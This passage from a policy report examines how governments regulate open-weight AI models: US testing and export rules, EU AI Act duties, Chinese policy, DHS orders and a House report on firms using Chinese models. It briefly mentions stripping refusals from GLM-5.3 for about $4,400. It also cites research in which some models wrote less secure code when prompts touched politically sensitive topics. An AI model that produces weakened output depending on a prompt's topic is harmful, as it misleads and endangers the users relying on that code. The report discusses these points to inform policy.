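The United States could require its own developers to pass a test before publishing weights, but a Chinese company could still publish its own. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too.

Without an agreement, the US government could forbid hosts and download sites under its jurisdiction from offering untested models. This would make dangerous models less convenient to use, but would not affect mirrors abroad or files already on private machines.

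The White House has so far preferred voluntary review. It has a seven-page framework dated 31 July, but withheld it when a campaign group sued for its release, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Outside developers and buyers therefore cannot read the framework.

A government can also test a model after publication, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Defenders can use the results to decide what to repair first, and businesses can learn about weak safeguards, but by then attackers have the model too.

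### Conditions on publication

US export law is poorly suited to stopping the publication of model weights. Its regulations generally exclude published software and technology, so it is unclear how an order like the June directive against Fable 5 could apply to weights that anyone can download. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the most capable models' weights, but it exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration dropped it that May.

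The European Union regulates developers that offer general-purpose models on its market, wherever they are based. Its AI Act partly exempts a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. That developer doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that others must keep for regulators and companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because weights reveal little about either.

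The licence has to allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the model. DeepSeek's MIT licence does, but Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 probably does not, because of its condition for large hosting companies.

The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that they are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. Publishing a model's details can replace some paperwork, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous. Developers of systemic-risk models have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

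The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. An efficient developer can therefore build a strong model without reaching it, but the European Commission can still classify the model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities.

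The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an open-weight model, a recall could affect only the official download, law-abiding hosts and future versions. Fines deter developers with European customers more than those that give their weights away and earn nothing in Europe.

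China encourages open releases while talking more about safety. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and warned about AI's advance in the same speech, The Wire China reports. The House committees cite a State Council directive to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". In October the commerce ministry said China gives equal weight to development and security and keeps AI "safe, controllable, and reliable", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry was defending Chinese companies against US restrictions, so the statement is weak evidence of new limits at home.

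China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they largely don't cover foreign downloads. Companies have set the clearest limits on publishing weights, as DeepSeek did in its December policy. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Since weights published in China are available everywhere, such a rule would in practice stop developers from publishing those models' weights. Its purpose might be to keep a technological advantage rather than to prevent misuse.

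### Rules on business use

The US government has not adopted the general ban that officials considered in July, but the Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had, along with other companies' products built on them. The order is dated 24 July, the day of the open letter, but became public only in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*).

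Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own servers and apps. The department warned that the company collects personal data that Chinese authorities could obtain, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). An agency that ran the weights on its own isolated machines would avoid those risks. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which self-hosting would not fix.

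In November the Trump administration considered requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage such use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. One of the government's own websites had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

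The House committees published their report on 20 November. The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, named three companies as examples:

| Company | Use of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls |
| Anysphere, maker of Cursor | Built its Composer 2 coding model on a Moonshot model, which became public only after an outside developer identified it |
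| DoorDash | Approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run |

The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive critical-infrastructure functions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also want an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These proposals to Congress and the administration do not bind companies.

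The chairmen warn that removing Chinese models once they are embedded could take years and cost taxpayers billions. They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. DoorDash's evidence suggests the problem is smaller for now. The company told the committees that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. The cost could still grow as companies build Chinese models into more products without recording the models' origin.

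Dependence on weights also differs from dependence on equipment, because a Chinese developer cannot switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded. Airbnb depends on that developer mainly for better versions. The committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). They also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, a problem that would remain if a company ran the models on its own servers.

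A ban on business use would do little to stop malicious users, who could still download the weights from a mirror and remove the refusals. Removing them from GLM-5.3 cost about $4,400 by the committees' figure and less by another estimate. A ban would also cost Chinese developers little self-hosting revenue, since Airbnb and DoorDash say they have paid those developers nothing. It could protect businesses from hidden flaws and reduce their reliance on Chinese developers. Those are reasonable aims, but some security teams would lose a tool that attackers could still use.

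### Responses after harm

Once someone has used a model to cause harm, authorities can prosecute the attacker if they can identify and reach them. Suing the developer would be harder. The law firm Mishcon de Reya knows of no precedent for holding a company negligent because someone used its open-weight model in a large attack. Permissive licences such as MIT also disclaim liability, though courts might not apply that disclaimer to victims who never agreed to it.

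The government can sanction foreign companies that are beyond the reach of its courts. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, the engineer who took confidential files from Google, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), an Associated Press report. That case involved trade secrets, not open weights. Punishment can also be uncertain. After the jury's verdict, a judge dismissed the espionage charges against Ding and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. Bessent has said the government could also sanction Chinese companies for distillation.

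Governments can reduce the damage without finding every copy of a model. They can help hospitals and utilities install software repairs, share warnings about new attacks, and keep vaccine factories ready. These measures also protect against leaked models and against governments that build their own.

### What each rule means for a buyer

For a business, many of these rules depend on where a model came from and who runs it.

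| Rule | Closed model | Hosted open-weight model | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | Little change for most buyers of American models | Chinese developers' own services may have less capacity | Existing weights still work; Chinese upgrades may come later |
| Mandatory tests for capable models | Launches may take longer | Hosts may have fewer strong models to offer | Weights that fail may never become available |
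| EU AI Act | The developer must supply documentation | The host may lose a model the Commission restricts | Downloaded copies remain, but official updates may stop |
| Proposed US bar on Chinese models | American models remain available | Contractors would need a non-Chinese model | The same, even on isolated machines |
| Proposed US disclosure rule | No change for American models | The customer would have to disclose Chinese models | The same, so it would need to know each model's origin |
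| Possible Chinese limits on overseas access | Chinese services could become unavailable | New Chinese models might not reach hosts | Existing weights still work, without successors |

The chip rule could make self-hosting harder for some of the customers who have the most reason to want it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, unless the customer has US headquarters and qualifies for an exclusion. For example, a Singaporean bank might want its own machines so that the US government cannot cut off its AI, but its supplier may need a US licence to send it the chips.

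Under the EU AI Act, a business that only runs or lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model does not normally take on the developer's duties. The European Commission's guidelines say it takes them on if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, a level almost no customer would reach. A business that uses a model for something the Act treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, has separate duties whether the model is open or closed.

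American federal contractors could face the largest change. If Congress adopts the chairmen's proposal and applies it to derivatives, a contractor would have to check the models inside its suppliers' products as well as its own. Otherwise, its programmers could break the rule by using a coding tool such as Cursor, whose customers had no easy way to trace its Composer 2 model to Moonshot. The contractor could switch to a closed American model or to an American open-weight one such as Nvidia's Nemotron, Reflection's Beam or Meta's Muse Glimmer. An open-weight model would let it keep self-hosting, but would probably be weaker. Among open-weight models in the ranking the committees used, the best American one was tenth, behind six from China.
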